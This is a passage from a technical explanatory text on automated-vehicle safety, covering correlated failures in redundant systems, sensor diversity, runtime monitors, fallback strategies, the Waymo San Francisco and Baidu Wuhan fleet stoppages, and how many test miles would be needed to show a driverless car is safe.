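David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee gave a mathematical explanation in 1985. Let θ(x), the difficulty of an input x, be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two teams that never communicate both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaged over all the inputs the system meets, this gives

probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

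The squared mean is the probability that both systems would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Because it is never negative, systems built by two teams using the same method cannot be expected to fail together less often than independent systems would, and they should fail together more often whenever some inputs are harder than others.

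Suppose that for 1% of inputs, each version has a 10% chance of failing, and that no version fails on the rest. The 1% might be inputs from the wet slopes.

- A single version fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of inputs, or 1 in 1,000.
- Independence predicts that two versions fail together on 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million.
- In fact both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, because they can only fail on the slopes, where each has a one in ten chance of doing so.

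Joint failure is 100 times more likely than it would be if the versions failed independently. So the extra version makes the system ten times as reliable rather than a thousand times, even though the teams shared nothing except the problem.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that teams can escape this result if they use deliberately different methods, so that different inputs are hard for each. With difficulties θ_A and θ_B for methods A and B, the formula becomes

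probability that both fail = (mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same kinds of input, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method A fails only on wet slopes and method B only on sharp bends. Each condition again occurs in 1% of inputs and causes a failure one time in ten. If no wet slope has a sharp bend, the two methods never fail together. If sharp bends are as common on wet slopes as elsewhere, they fail together once in a million inputs, the rate expected if their failures were independent.

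Bishop gives a real example of negative correlation from a follow-up to the reactor project. The researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often pairs of them caused errors together. Some pairs never did, because the fault in one program could only produce a wrong 1 and the fault in the other only a wrong 0. Other pairs did so far more often than chance. The developers had planned neither result, so choosing different methods does not guarantee different weaknesses.

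### What each sensor misses

The most obvious way to apply Littlewood and Miller's idea to a vehicle is to use different kinds of sensor. A camera records reflected light, a radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes, and a lidar does the same with laser pulses.

| Sensor | Strong at | Weak at |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, signs, traffic lights, lane markings | Glare, darkness, fog and dust; software usually has to infer distance |
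| Radar | Distance and relative speed, even in fog or at night | Fine shapes; separating a stopped car from echoes off a bridge or a sign |
| Lidar | Distance and three-dimensional shape, day or night | Dense fog, heavy rain and spray; glass, mirrors and very dark surfaces; the colour of a traffic light |

Low sun is hard for the camera but makes little difference to radar, and the formula gives a lower probability of joint failure when difficulties differ in this way. Other situations are hard for all three sensors. For example, a child who steps out from behind a parked van is mostly hidden from every sensor on the roof until the last moment.

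Engineers can combine sensor data early or late. In early fusion, one neural network (a program that learns its task from examples) processes the data from all the sensors. It can combine weak evidence, such as a faint outline in the camera image and a handful of lidar points, but a mistake in that network affects everything. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector. Separate software then merges the detectors' lists of objects, and it needs a rule for cases where the detectors disagree.

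Suppose a self-driving taxi has a camera detector and a lidar detector. Each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and reports a pedestrian who isn't there once in 100 hours (these figures are invented). If the taxi brakes whenever either detector reports someone, and their errors are independent, it misses one pedestrian in a million but brakes unnecessarily twice in 100 hours. If it brakes only when both report someone, it almost never brakes unnecessarily, but it misses about two pedestrians in 1,000, twice as many as with one detector. Unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, so developers can't simply choose the rule that misses the fewest pedestrians.

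### Learned detectors share errors

Most modern detectors are neural networks trained on recordings in which people have labeled pedestrians, cars and other objects. If the recordings include few people in wheelchairs, that gap may cause both the camera detector and the lidar detector to miss them, even though each sensor registers the wheelchair clearly.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and measured how strongly their errors coincided. Each network misread about 9% of the letters. When both networks in a pair had learned from the same examples, the correlation between their errors was 0.71, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always err together. At that correlation, when one network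 misreads a letter, the other misreads it too about 73% of the time, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

Changing the network's structure or its random starting values made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate sets of examples lowered the correlation to about 0.58. On small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the correlation was a little higher, about 0.74 with the same examples and 0.65 with separate ones. Some of the correlation may have nothing to do with training, since a badly scrawled letter is hard for any reader. Such a letter would have a high value of θ in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

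Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make two networks' errors less correlated by penalising them during training for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty raised their combined accuracy by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from 91% to about 72%.

Giving the networks different inputs worked better. The researchers showed five networks the same three-dimensional model of a handwritten digit, each from a different angle, as a simplified version of using different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.25 without any penalty. However, these networks were also less accurate, so the comparison with the letters is rough. None of the experiments used road scenes or real radar and lidar. The results support using different sensors rather than adding a second network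 to the same camera, but they don't provide a figure for an actual car.

Sensor diversity also doesn't help when every sensor measures the scene correctly but the software misinterprets it. Waymo's cars have entered closed lanes even though their hardware was working.

### Can cameras do it alone?

In mid-2021, Tesla began to move away from sensor diversity by dropping radar from its cars and relying only on cameras. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses this camera-only approach. FSD is a Level 2 system, so a human driver has to watch the road.

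Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave against using radar. One is that the cameras had become so good that radar lowered the ratio of useful signal to noise. This is plausible for a coarse radar. If the radar reports an obstacle where the camera shows a clear road under a bridge, the software has to choose between them, because two channels can't produce a majority. But the argument depends on the quality of the particular radar and the software that uses it, so it might not hold for a better radar. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on an Electrek article, adds that Musk privately conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would outperform cameras alone, but held that no satisfactory radar was available at the time.

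Musk also argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. Critics, including Jalopnik's writer, ask why anyone would give up equipment that can perceive what people cannot, especially since radar works well in conditions that blind a camera. The article claims the same for lidar, but this is too generous because dense fog also scatters laser light. The comparison with people suggests that driving by sight alone is possible, but it doesn't show that a second kind of sensor would add no safety. People also crash in fog, and careful drivers slow down only if they notice that they can't see.

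The US investigation concerns this last ability. When Tesla moved to cameras only, it added software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the image and to warn the driver. In terms of the earlier redundancy formulas, the driver is the standby spare, and safety depends on the detector's coverage. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes, including one in November 2023 that killed a pedestrian. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, and by then it had counted nine crashes.

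NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed so far, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its vision, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In Tesla's answers, NHTSA found other crashes in which the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. Gaps in Tesla's data may have led it to report too few crashes.

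The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA (2026) says it is focusing on whether the system detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond, so it is not directly deciding whether cars need radar. But in its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. According to 快科技, Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency is examining six more crashes for a possible link. The case was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

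Nine crashes cannot settle the dispute, because no crash rate can be calculated without the miles driven, and nobody has published a comparison of the same software with and without radar. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly miles driven in each mode and for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the change to cameras. Those data would be far better evidence than arguments about human eyes. The crashes do show, however, that Tesla's software cannot always detect when its cameras have stopped seeing properly. A working radar could at least have given it a conflicting reading.

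The question matters more when there is no driver to warn. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few of its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency opened an audit the same day, but it concerns how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal standards, not how well they detect their surroundings.

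### Can two systems halve the problem of testing?

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and automated driving technology, builds one perception system that uses only cameras and a separate one that uses radar and lidar. It calls the combination True Redundancy. Mobileye claims that this design greatly reduces the testing needed, because its engineers can validate each system separately.

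Suppose, for illustration, that the taxi must overlook a dangerous obstacle no more than once in 100 million miles. To check this directly, the developers would have to drive it hundreds of millions of miles. But if two systems fail independently, and the taxi is in danger only when both fail in the same mile, each system can fail as often as once in 10,000 miles, because 10,000 × 10,000 is 100 million. The developers can check that rate by driving tens of thousands of miles.

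Gottschalk and colleagues, who do not discuss Mobileye, work out what happens to this kind of argument if the errors are correlated. For two systems that each fail with a small probability p, and whose errors have correlation ρ (rho),

probability that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

This has almost the same form as the beta-factor formula, and ρ reduces the benefit of redundancy just as β does. With ρ at only 0.01, each system in the example may fail no more than about once in a million miles, so the necessary testing falls by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. In the researchers' most favourable estimate, directly testing a perception system would take 1.5 trillion labelled video frames. Two independent systems would need 52 million, but two with a correlation of 0.01 would need 37 billion. The researchers consider even 37 billion frames hardly feasible, and the correlations in their experiments were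 far above 0.01.

Mobileye could reasonably answer that a camera and a radar are much less alike than two views of a handwritten digit, so their errors may have a very low correlation. Proving this is harder. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Intuitively, developers can't show that joint failures occur no more than once in 100 million miles without driving that far. An engineer could avoid the driving by arguing from the physics of the sensors, but would then be assuming independence again.

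Two separate systems can still make the vehicle much safer, even if nobody can say by how much, and each can help find the other's mistakes. Software engineers use an equivalent method called back-to-back testing, in which they run different versions of a program on the same inputs and investigate every discrepancy. Bishop reports that this found 31 of 33 distinct faults in a rerun of the reactor project. Two other experiments, which counted a fault as found only if a correct majority outvoted the faulty version, found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. A taxi fleet could similarly record every moment when the camera system and the radar-lidar system disagree, and people would only need to review those moments. The method misses the dangerous case in which both systems overlook the same pedestrian, because they then agree.

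### A simple monitor for a complex planner

Developers can build one complicated system and a much simpler one that checks it, instead of two complicated systems. The planner, which may be a large neural network, chooses the taxi's path and speed. A runtime monitor checks each plan before the taxi carries it out. If the plan breaks a safety rule, the monitor rejects it and commands a simple maneuver, such as braking in the lane.

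One rule might be that the taxi must always be able to stop before the nearest obstacle. At 40 miles an hour it covers about 18 metres a second. If the brakes respond after half a second and then slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs about 41 metres to stop, 9 before braking begins and 32 while braking. If the planner commands the taxi to keep its speed with a stationary truck 35 metres ahead, the monitor brakes. This check needs only a few inputs and a short program, so engineers can test it very thoroughly and may be able to prove mathematically that the program follows the rule, which nobody can do for the planner. This resembles the split in ISO 26262 that puts one channel at level D and leaves the other under ordinary quality management.

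Airbus used a related design in which both halves are full programs. Bishop describes pairs of computers that run different software, with one computer monitoring the other. If their results differ by more than a set tolerance, the pair shuts down and another pair with a different mix of software takes over. A pair gives a dangerous output only if both programs are wrong. If each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, and faulty programs always fail alike, a pair is unsafe in 1 case in 100, compared with about 3 in 100 for three programs that vote. But a pair stops working when its programs disagree, so something else has to keep the aircraft flying.

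A monitor's proof holds only if its assumptions are true. On ice, the taxi might slow by only 2 metres per second every second and need 89 metres to stop instead of 41, so a monitor that assumed dry asphalt would approve a plan that ends in a collision. The monitor also needs sensor data showing that the truck is there. If it relies on the same detector as the planner, and that detector misses the truck, both will treat the road as clear. Giving the monitor its own radar or lidar reduces this risk, but the errors of the two systems may still be correlated. Developers could make the monitor more cautious, but the taxi would then often brake unnecessarily.

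Even with perfect sensors, the monitor catches only violations that someone could specify. Stopping distance is easy to write as a formula, but considerate driving past a school is not, as Burton and McDermid's example illustrates. A lane of fresh concrete is flat and has nothing standing in it, so a plan to drive down it passes every check for obstacles. Engineers can add a rule about wet concrete, but they may not think of it until a taxi has driven into some.

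## What happens when the system cannot continue by itself?

When a monitor rejects the planner's path, the taxi needs some other course of action, and braking in the lane is only the simplest one. Developers therefore plan a sequence of fallbacks. Suppose the taxi's front lidar fails on a city street:

1. A self-test detects that the lidar has stopped sending data.
2. The software degrades the driving. It might hold the taxi to 25 miles an hour, leave longer gaps and avoid left turns across traffic, because the cameras and radar now have to do the lidar's work.
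3. If the taxi then meets a scene that the software cannot resolve, such as a truck unloading across the lane, it sends a request for help to a person in a control room.
4. If no usable answer arrives, or the fault is too serious for the taxi to go on, the software brings it to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop.

A serious fault skips the middle steps. If one of the two braking systems fails, the taxi should probably stop soon, even if the control room disagrees. An unfamiliar scene can start the sequence at the request for help, even when every part is working. Such a scene is harder to detect than a failed lidar because the software has to recognise that its own interpretation is doubtful. Many detectors attach a confidence score to each object, and a low score can trigger the request. But a detector can also give a wrong answer a high score. If the software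 classifies wet concrete as clear road with a high score, nothing triggers a slowdown, a request for help or any other fallback.

### Where should it stop?

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, and steering for a few seconds | Traffic from behind; a blocked road |
| Pull over | Steering, brakes and enough sensors to find a free space | A lane change with a poor view; no space to stop in |
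| Finish the trip | Nearly everything, for several more minutes | A second fault on the way |

Stopping in the lane needs the least equipment, but on a fast road it can be the most dangerous choice. Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped in its lane on a 65-mile-an-hour road. A truck swerves around it, and the driver behind the truck first sees the taxi 80 metres ahead. If she is travelling at 65 miles an hour, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, she needs about 128 metres to stop, so she hits the taxi at nearly 50 miles an hour. At 40 miles an hour she would need 59 metres and would stop about 20 metres short of the taxi.

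A taxi stopped on a narrow street is less likely to cause a bad crash, but it can block an ambulance. A human driver who hears the siren can mount the kerb or back into a driveway. A taxi that stopped because its software couldn't interpret the street may be unable to do either, and the ambulance crew has no driver to ask to move. This concern predates the recent outages. Before California approved commercial robotaxi service in August 2023, San Francisco's transportation and fire officials flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic, according to Fortune.

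Pulling over takes a robotaxi out of traffic but requires more driving, which can itself cause harm. This happened in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with an injured pedestrian underneath it.

Finishing the trip may be the safest response to a minor fault. Suppose the taxi has lost one of its two steering channels, the other fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and the destination is ten minutes away. The chance of losing all steering on the way is one in 60,000. If one stop in 1,000 on that road ended in a rear-end collision (an invented figure), stopping in the lane would be far worse. This calculation assumes the channels fail independently, so if water is getting into both, the taxi should stop at the first safe place.

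The choice therefore depends on the fault and the road, and the standard vocabulary does not settle it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to SAE International's concept of a minimal risk condition. In his view, a system that keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for advice belongs at Level 4. If it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label. However, Level 3 assumes that a person is ready to take over, and a driverless taxi has no such person on board.

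### One control room for the whole fleet

In remote assistance, people elsewhere give advice or confirmation to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. It differs from remote driving, in which a person steers over a video link. With a half-second delay, a remotely driven taxi at 40 miles an hour would travel 9 metres before a command took effect. Remote assistance tolerates such delays because the software on board still steers and brakes.

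In a typical exchange, the taxi sends its camera images with a narrow question, such as whether the traffic light ahead is out. The assistant picks an answer, which the software checks against the sensor data before acting and may reject. Smith suspects that this can leave a vehicle stuck even when the connection works, if the software rejects everything the assistants can recommend.

A company with one assistant per taxi would save little on drivers, so a few people serve the whole fleet. Suppose 1,000 taxis each send one request an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. That makes 8.3 hours of work every hour, enough to occupy about eight people if requests came at even intervals. Because requests come at random, the company needs extra assistants. By the standard queueing formula, a taxi would wait 34 seconds on average with nine assistants, and between one and two seconds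 with 12.

Now suppose a citywide event makes every taxi send a request every 5 minutes. The workload rises twelvefold, to 100 hours of work per hour, so the company needs 100 people. If it has only its usual 12, they can answer 24 requests a minute, at 30 seconds each. Each taxi drives for 5 minutes after an answer and then needs another, so only 24 × 5, or 120, taxis can be moving at once. The other 880 stand still, and each waits about 36 minutes for help. The jam would build quickly, with about 760 taxis standing still within ten minutes.

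The arrangement works only if taxis seldom need help at the same time. It fails when one event affects every taxi at once, much as a common-cause failure disables both channels of a redundant pair.

Smith has seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and he warns that a poor one can make delays grow far beyond what the shortage of staff would explain. For example, if requests were handled strictly in the order they arrived and the taxi at the front of a jam sent its request last, the assistants would spend their time advising the taxis behind it, which cannot move until someone deals with the front taxi.

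### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On Saturday 20 December, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune describes videos of Waymo taxis stopping abruptly at dead signals with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the intersection, while other drivers swerved around them. One resident counted five at the intersection outside his flat. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

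Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, attributes the problem to delays in the control room. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the traffic rules require, but it occasionally sends a request for confirmation first. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

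The 7,000 crossings show that the software could handle dark signals. They don't give a success rate, because Waymo did not publish how many taxis got stuck, how many requests came in or how long the answers took.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies self-driving vehicle safety, agreed that the fault did not appear to be in the cars' software. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many robotaxis needing help at once. He told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the vehicles began to have trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

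His advice to suspend early is sound for the traffic, but it also takes away a means of travel. The resident with five taxis at his junction needed a car to reach the airport because the power cut had closed his train station. If people in a city come to depend on robotaxis, they will want them most when the trains stop. Suspending service also requires getting the vehicles off the road. Waymo directed its taxis to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion.

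Smith, who wrote most of his comments before Waymo gave its explanation, considered whether the power cut had disabled the wireless network and, with it, all remote assistance. Waymo's account suggests instead that remote assistance was slow to respond. A longer outage or an earthquake could still disable the network, in which case extra staff would not help.

Waymo's main remedy was a software update that gives every taxi information about regional power cuts, so that it can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the invented fleet above, removing nine in ten confirmation requests would cut the staff needed during the outage from 100 to 10, whereas no company could hire 90 more people in an afternoon. However, each confirmation was also a check on the software's judgement, so fewer of them could mean more mistakes at dark junctions. The update only covers power cuts. A flood or an evacuation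 would pose different problems, so Waymo's promise to improve its emergency procedures and coordinate them with the city matters too.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Just before nine on a Tuesday evening, traffic police in Wuhan, China, began to receive calls about driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service standing in the road. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) describes videos of the taxis on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic police officer said that at least 100 were affected, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Other press estimates range from 80 to about 200.

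Some passengers got help much faster than others. One, whose taxi stopped just after a turn, read on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, he pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, opened the door and walked away. Another passenger, a Mr Lu, recounts in HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* that his taxi stopped in the middle of an elevated road, with large trucks speeding past on both sides. Pressing the SOS button didn't help, and his calls from the back-seat screen kept cutting out. After nearly two hours the taxi drove itself to the shoulder, but he still didn't dare to get out. The police and an Apollo Go employee didn't reach him until about 11 p.m.

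That late move to the shoulder suggests that the car's steering, brakes and sensors still worked. The danger came from the stop itself. According to press accounts, several other vehicles ran into stationary taxis from behind, though the police reported no injuries.

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", which they called a preliminary finding. The press has offered two more detailed explanations:

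- 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published a hundred days later, blames a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. The lost link triggered the minimal-risk routine, which stopped each car where it was. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) also mentions a fault in the cloud system.
- NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese summary of reports by Nikkei Asia and Reuters, cites a preliminary inquiry that blamed Baidu's engineers. They had ordered cars to stop on the spot, without authorisation, in order to collect data. Carscoops (2026) attributes the same story to an unnamed source.

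Nobody has publicly confirmed either version. A Wuhan transport official promised in April that the findings would be published, and NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the link broke, the cars needed a way to keep driving without it, at least to the next exit. If engineers sent a bad order, the link worked and delivered it to every car, so better protection against lost connections would not have helped. Baidu would have needed a rule that new commands be tested on a few parked cars first, or onboard software that responds to a stop command on a highway by pulling the car onto the shoulder.

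### Permits and the Chinese standard

In response to the outage, China's regulators stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles nationwide in April, according to unnamed sources in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The suspension prevented companies from expanding their fleets, starting new test projects or entering new cities, but existing services outside Wuhan continued. Officials also told local governments to review their own programmes and monitor safety more closely.

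The review ended in late June, and cities gradually resumed issuing permits, as The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July. By early August, people could again call an Apollo Go taxi in parts of Wuhan, mostly in outlying districts with simpler traffic.

According to 凤凰网's paraphrase, the draft of China's mandatory national standard for automated driving, completed on 16 June, requires the onboard system to carry out a reasonable strategy by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The system may not leave the problem to remote staff. Regulators approved the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It covers Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The industry ministry's summary in 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) mentions requirements for when a minimal-risk routine must start and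 how it must run, but not remote assistance specifically. A Baidu subsidiary was one of the companies that helped draft the standard, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

The standard also requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human. That test is quite demanding in the Wuhan case, because a competent driver whose phone loses its signal on an elevated highway keeps driving.

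The rule on remote help would improve the design because safety would no longer depend on remote assistance, which would only get a taxi moving sooner. But testers would have to decide much of what counts as "reasonable", and onboard software will be unable to resolve some situations. For example, a taxi that has no connection and doesn't recognize a police officer's hand signals can only wait or guess, though the rule can require it to wait in a safer place than the middle lane.

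### Safe for one taxi, unsafe for a hundred

An industry source quoted by HK01 defended the Wuhan stops as the result of a safety self-check, a deliberate strategy for protecting people. But 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, reports the view of the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr and others that stopping can be the right response for one vehicle and still endanger a city's traffic when dozens stop together.

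The harm grows faster than the number of stopped taxis because they share the same roads and recovery crews. Suppose a company has five crews in a city, and each needs half an hour to reach and move a taxi. If one taxi stops, a crew has moved it after 30 minutes, and other drivers use the next lane in the meantime. If 100 stop, the last one stays in the road for ten hours. By then some of them will have blocked the next lane too, and the crews have to get through the same jam. Smith noticed that some of the San Francisco taxis were blocking other taxis, and he suspects that this gridlock is hard to clear if the system treats every vehicle as independent.

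Engineers assessing a single driverless taxi could correctly show that stopping in the lane when it cannot continue adds very little risk per trip, because this happens rarely and blocks the lane for only a few minutes. That conclusion holds only if taxis don't stop in large numbers at the same time. To assess the fallback for a fleet, engineers also have to ask what could trigger it everywhere at once, such as a power cut, a lost network, a faulty update or a mistaken command.

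Developers can reduce the disruption from such an event by letting each taxi drive on slowly to a preselected stopping place, spreading those places out, and automatically suspending new trips when the queue of requests passes a limit. Some of the preparation has to involve the city. In late 2024, a year before the San Francisco outage, a US federal advisory committee recommended emergency plans for automated transport. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for plans that assume lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants and recovery crews. Smith points out that the local officials who know the most about such emergencies often have the least power over the companies.

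### When a drone loses its link

Small drones lose their control links fairly often, so manufacturers plan for it. A drone cannot wait in place for hours as a car can, because hovering drains its battery, often within half an hour. Many models therefore hover for only a few seconds in case the signal comes back, then climb to a preset height, fly back to the take-off point and land. The pilot can usually choose another response before the flight, such as landing on the spot, which makes sense indoors or under trees, where the drone would hit something if it climbed.

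The drone's return routine needs no help from the ground, and the Chinese draft would require cars to manage without outside help too. This is easier for a drone because the sky above a field is much emptier than a street. Someone still has to check before take-off that the preset height clears the nearest crane, that the battery will last against the wind, and that the take-off point won't move, as it could if the pilot launches from a boat.

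Pilots of larger uncrewed aircraft usually agree on the lost-link route with air traffic control in advance, so controllers can keep other aircraft away from it. A delivery company with 50 drones in the air also has to plan for all of them losing their link at once. If its radio mast fails and every drone follows the standard routine, all 50 will head for the same landing pad at the same height.

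## How much failure-free driving would prove a system safe?

Developers need to know how often things go wrong to choose between fallbacks, or between two sensors and three, but most of the rates in the examples so far are hypothetical. They can estimate real rates by running the system and counting its failures. This works well for frequent failures such as flat tyres. Deaths are rare even among human drivers, so a long run without one can be surprisingly weak evidence that the system is safe.

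### The failure-free formula

Assume that the taxi has the same small probability r of causing a death in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no effect on the next.

1. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r.
2. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small.
3. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, the testers need a run so long that a taxi with rate r would have had at most a 1 − C chance of completing it without a death.
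4. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, testers need a failure-free drive about three times as long as the average distance between failures at that rate, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this to American roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the projected rate for 2025 was 1.10. Dividing 3 by the 2013 rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance rises to about 420 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to about 64 million at 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes accept for components.

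The 95% confidence level means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of completing the 275 million miles without a death. It is not the probability that the taxi is safe. Fleets safer than human drivers would also often fail this test. A fleet twice as safe would pass only 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time, so a death during the test doesn't show that the fleet is worse than human drivers.

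### After a death, and for a 20% improvement

If people die during the test, the developers can still make the same claim, but they need more miles. Kalra and Paddock's formula for imperfect vehicles gives about 435 million miles for one death, 578 million for two and nearly 1.6 billion for ten.

Developers should decide before the test how many deaths it will allow. If they plan to stop at 275 million miles but extend the test to 435 million after one death, they give a dangerous fleet a second chance to pass. A fleet with the same fatality rate as human drivers would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

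Showing that the taxi is *better* than people by a modest margin takes far longer. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower than theirs, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the taxis about 43. Chance alone typically moves such a count up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is just enough to establish the difference at 95% confidence. A fleet that really is 20% better would still fail the test half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that giving it an 80% chance of passing would require 11 billion miles, which would take their 100 cars about 500 years. A 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles.

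Injuries and crashes happen much more often than deaths, and the required distance shrinks in proportion:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no such event in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

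Injury rates are an unreliable guide to death rates, because the ratio between them may be different for machines. Human drivers injure about 70 people for each one they kill. A taxi that avoids nearly all minor collisions, but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian and hits him without braking, might injure only 30 people per death. If it injured people half as often as human drivers do, it would still kill 1.28 people per 100 million miles, more than human drivers do. The human figures for injuries and crashes are also less reliable than those for deaths. Kalra and Paddock mention an estimate that would put the true crash rate at 382 per 100 million miles instead of 190, because many small crashes go unreported.

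*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers could not prove a driverless car safe by test driving alone before selling it to the public. Waymo has since reported more than 200 million driverless miles, so a fleet can evidently cover the kind of distance such a proof would require. But it did so largely by carrying passengers, so the public shared the road with its taxis while the evidence was still being collected.

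### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target for a catastrophic failure condition is far stricter, at about one per billion flight hours. By the same formula, testers would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years on one unit, to show at 95% confidence that a flight control program meets it. Air data units of the type that failed on Qantas 72 had run for 128 million hours in airline service, about 4% of the 3 billion hours required.

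*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1990s paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, gives a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testing one unit until it failed would take over a million years on average. With ten thousand units running at once, it would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten units, and that one failure is too few for a good estimate.

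Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two software reliability researchers in London, reached a parallel result at about the same time by asking how long a system with a clean record will probably stay clean. If the assessor starts with no information about the failure rate, treating every rate as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure

probability of another s hours without a failure = t / (t + s)

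When s equals t, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. An assessor needs a failure-free record of about a billion hours, or some other kind of evidence, to be even moderately confident about the next billion.

### Does fixing bugs get there faster?

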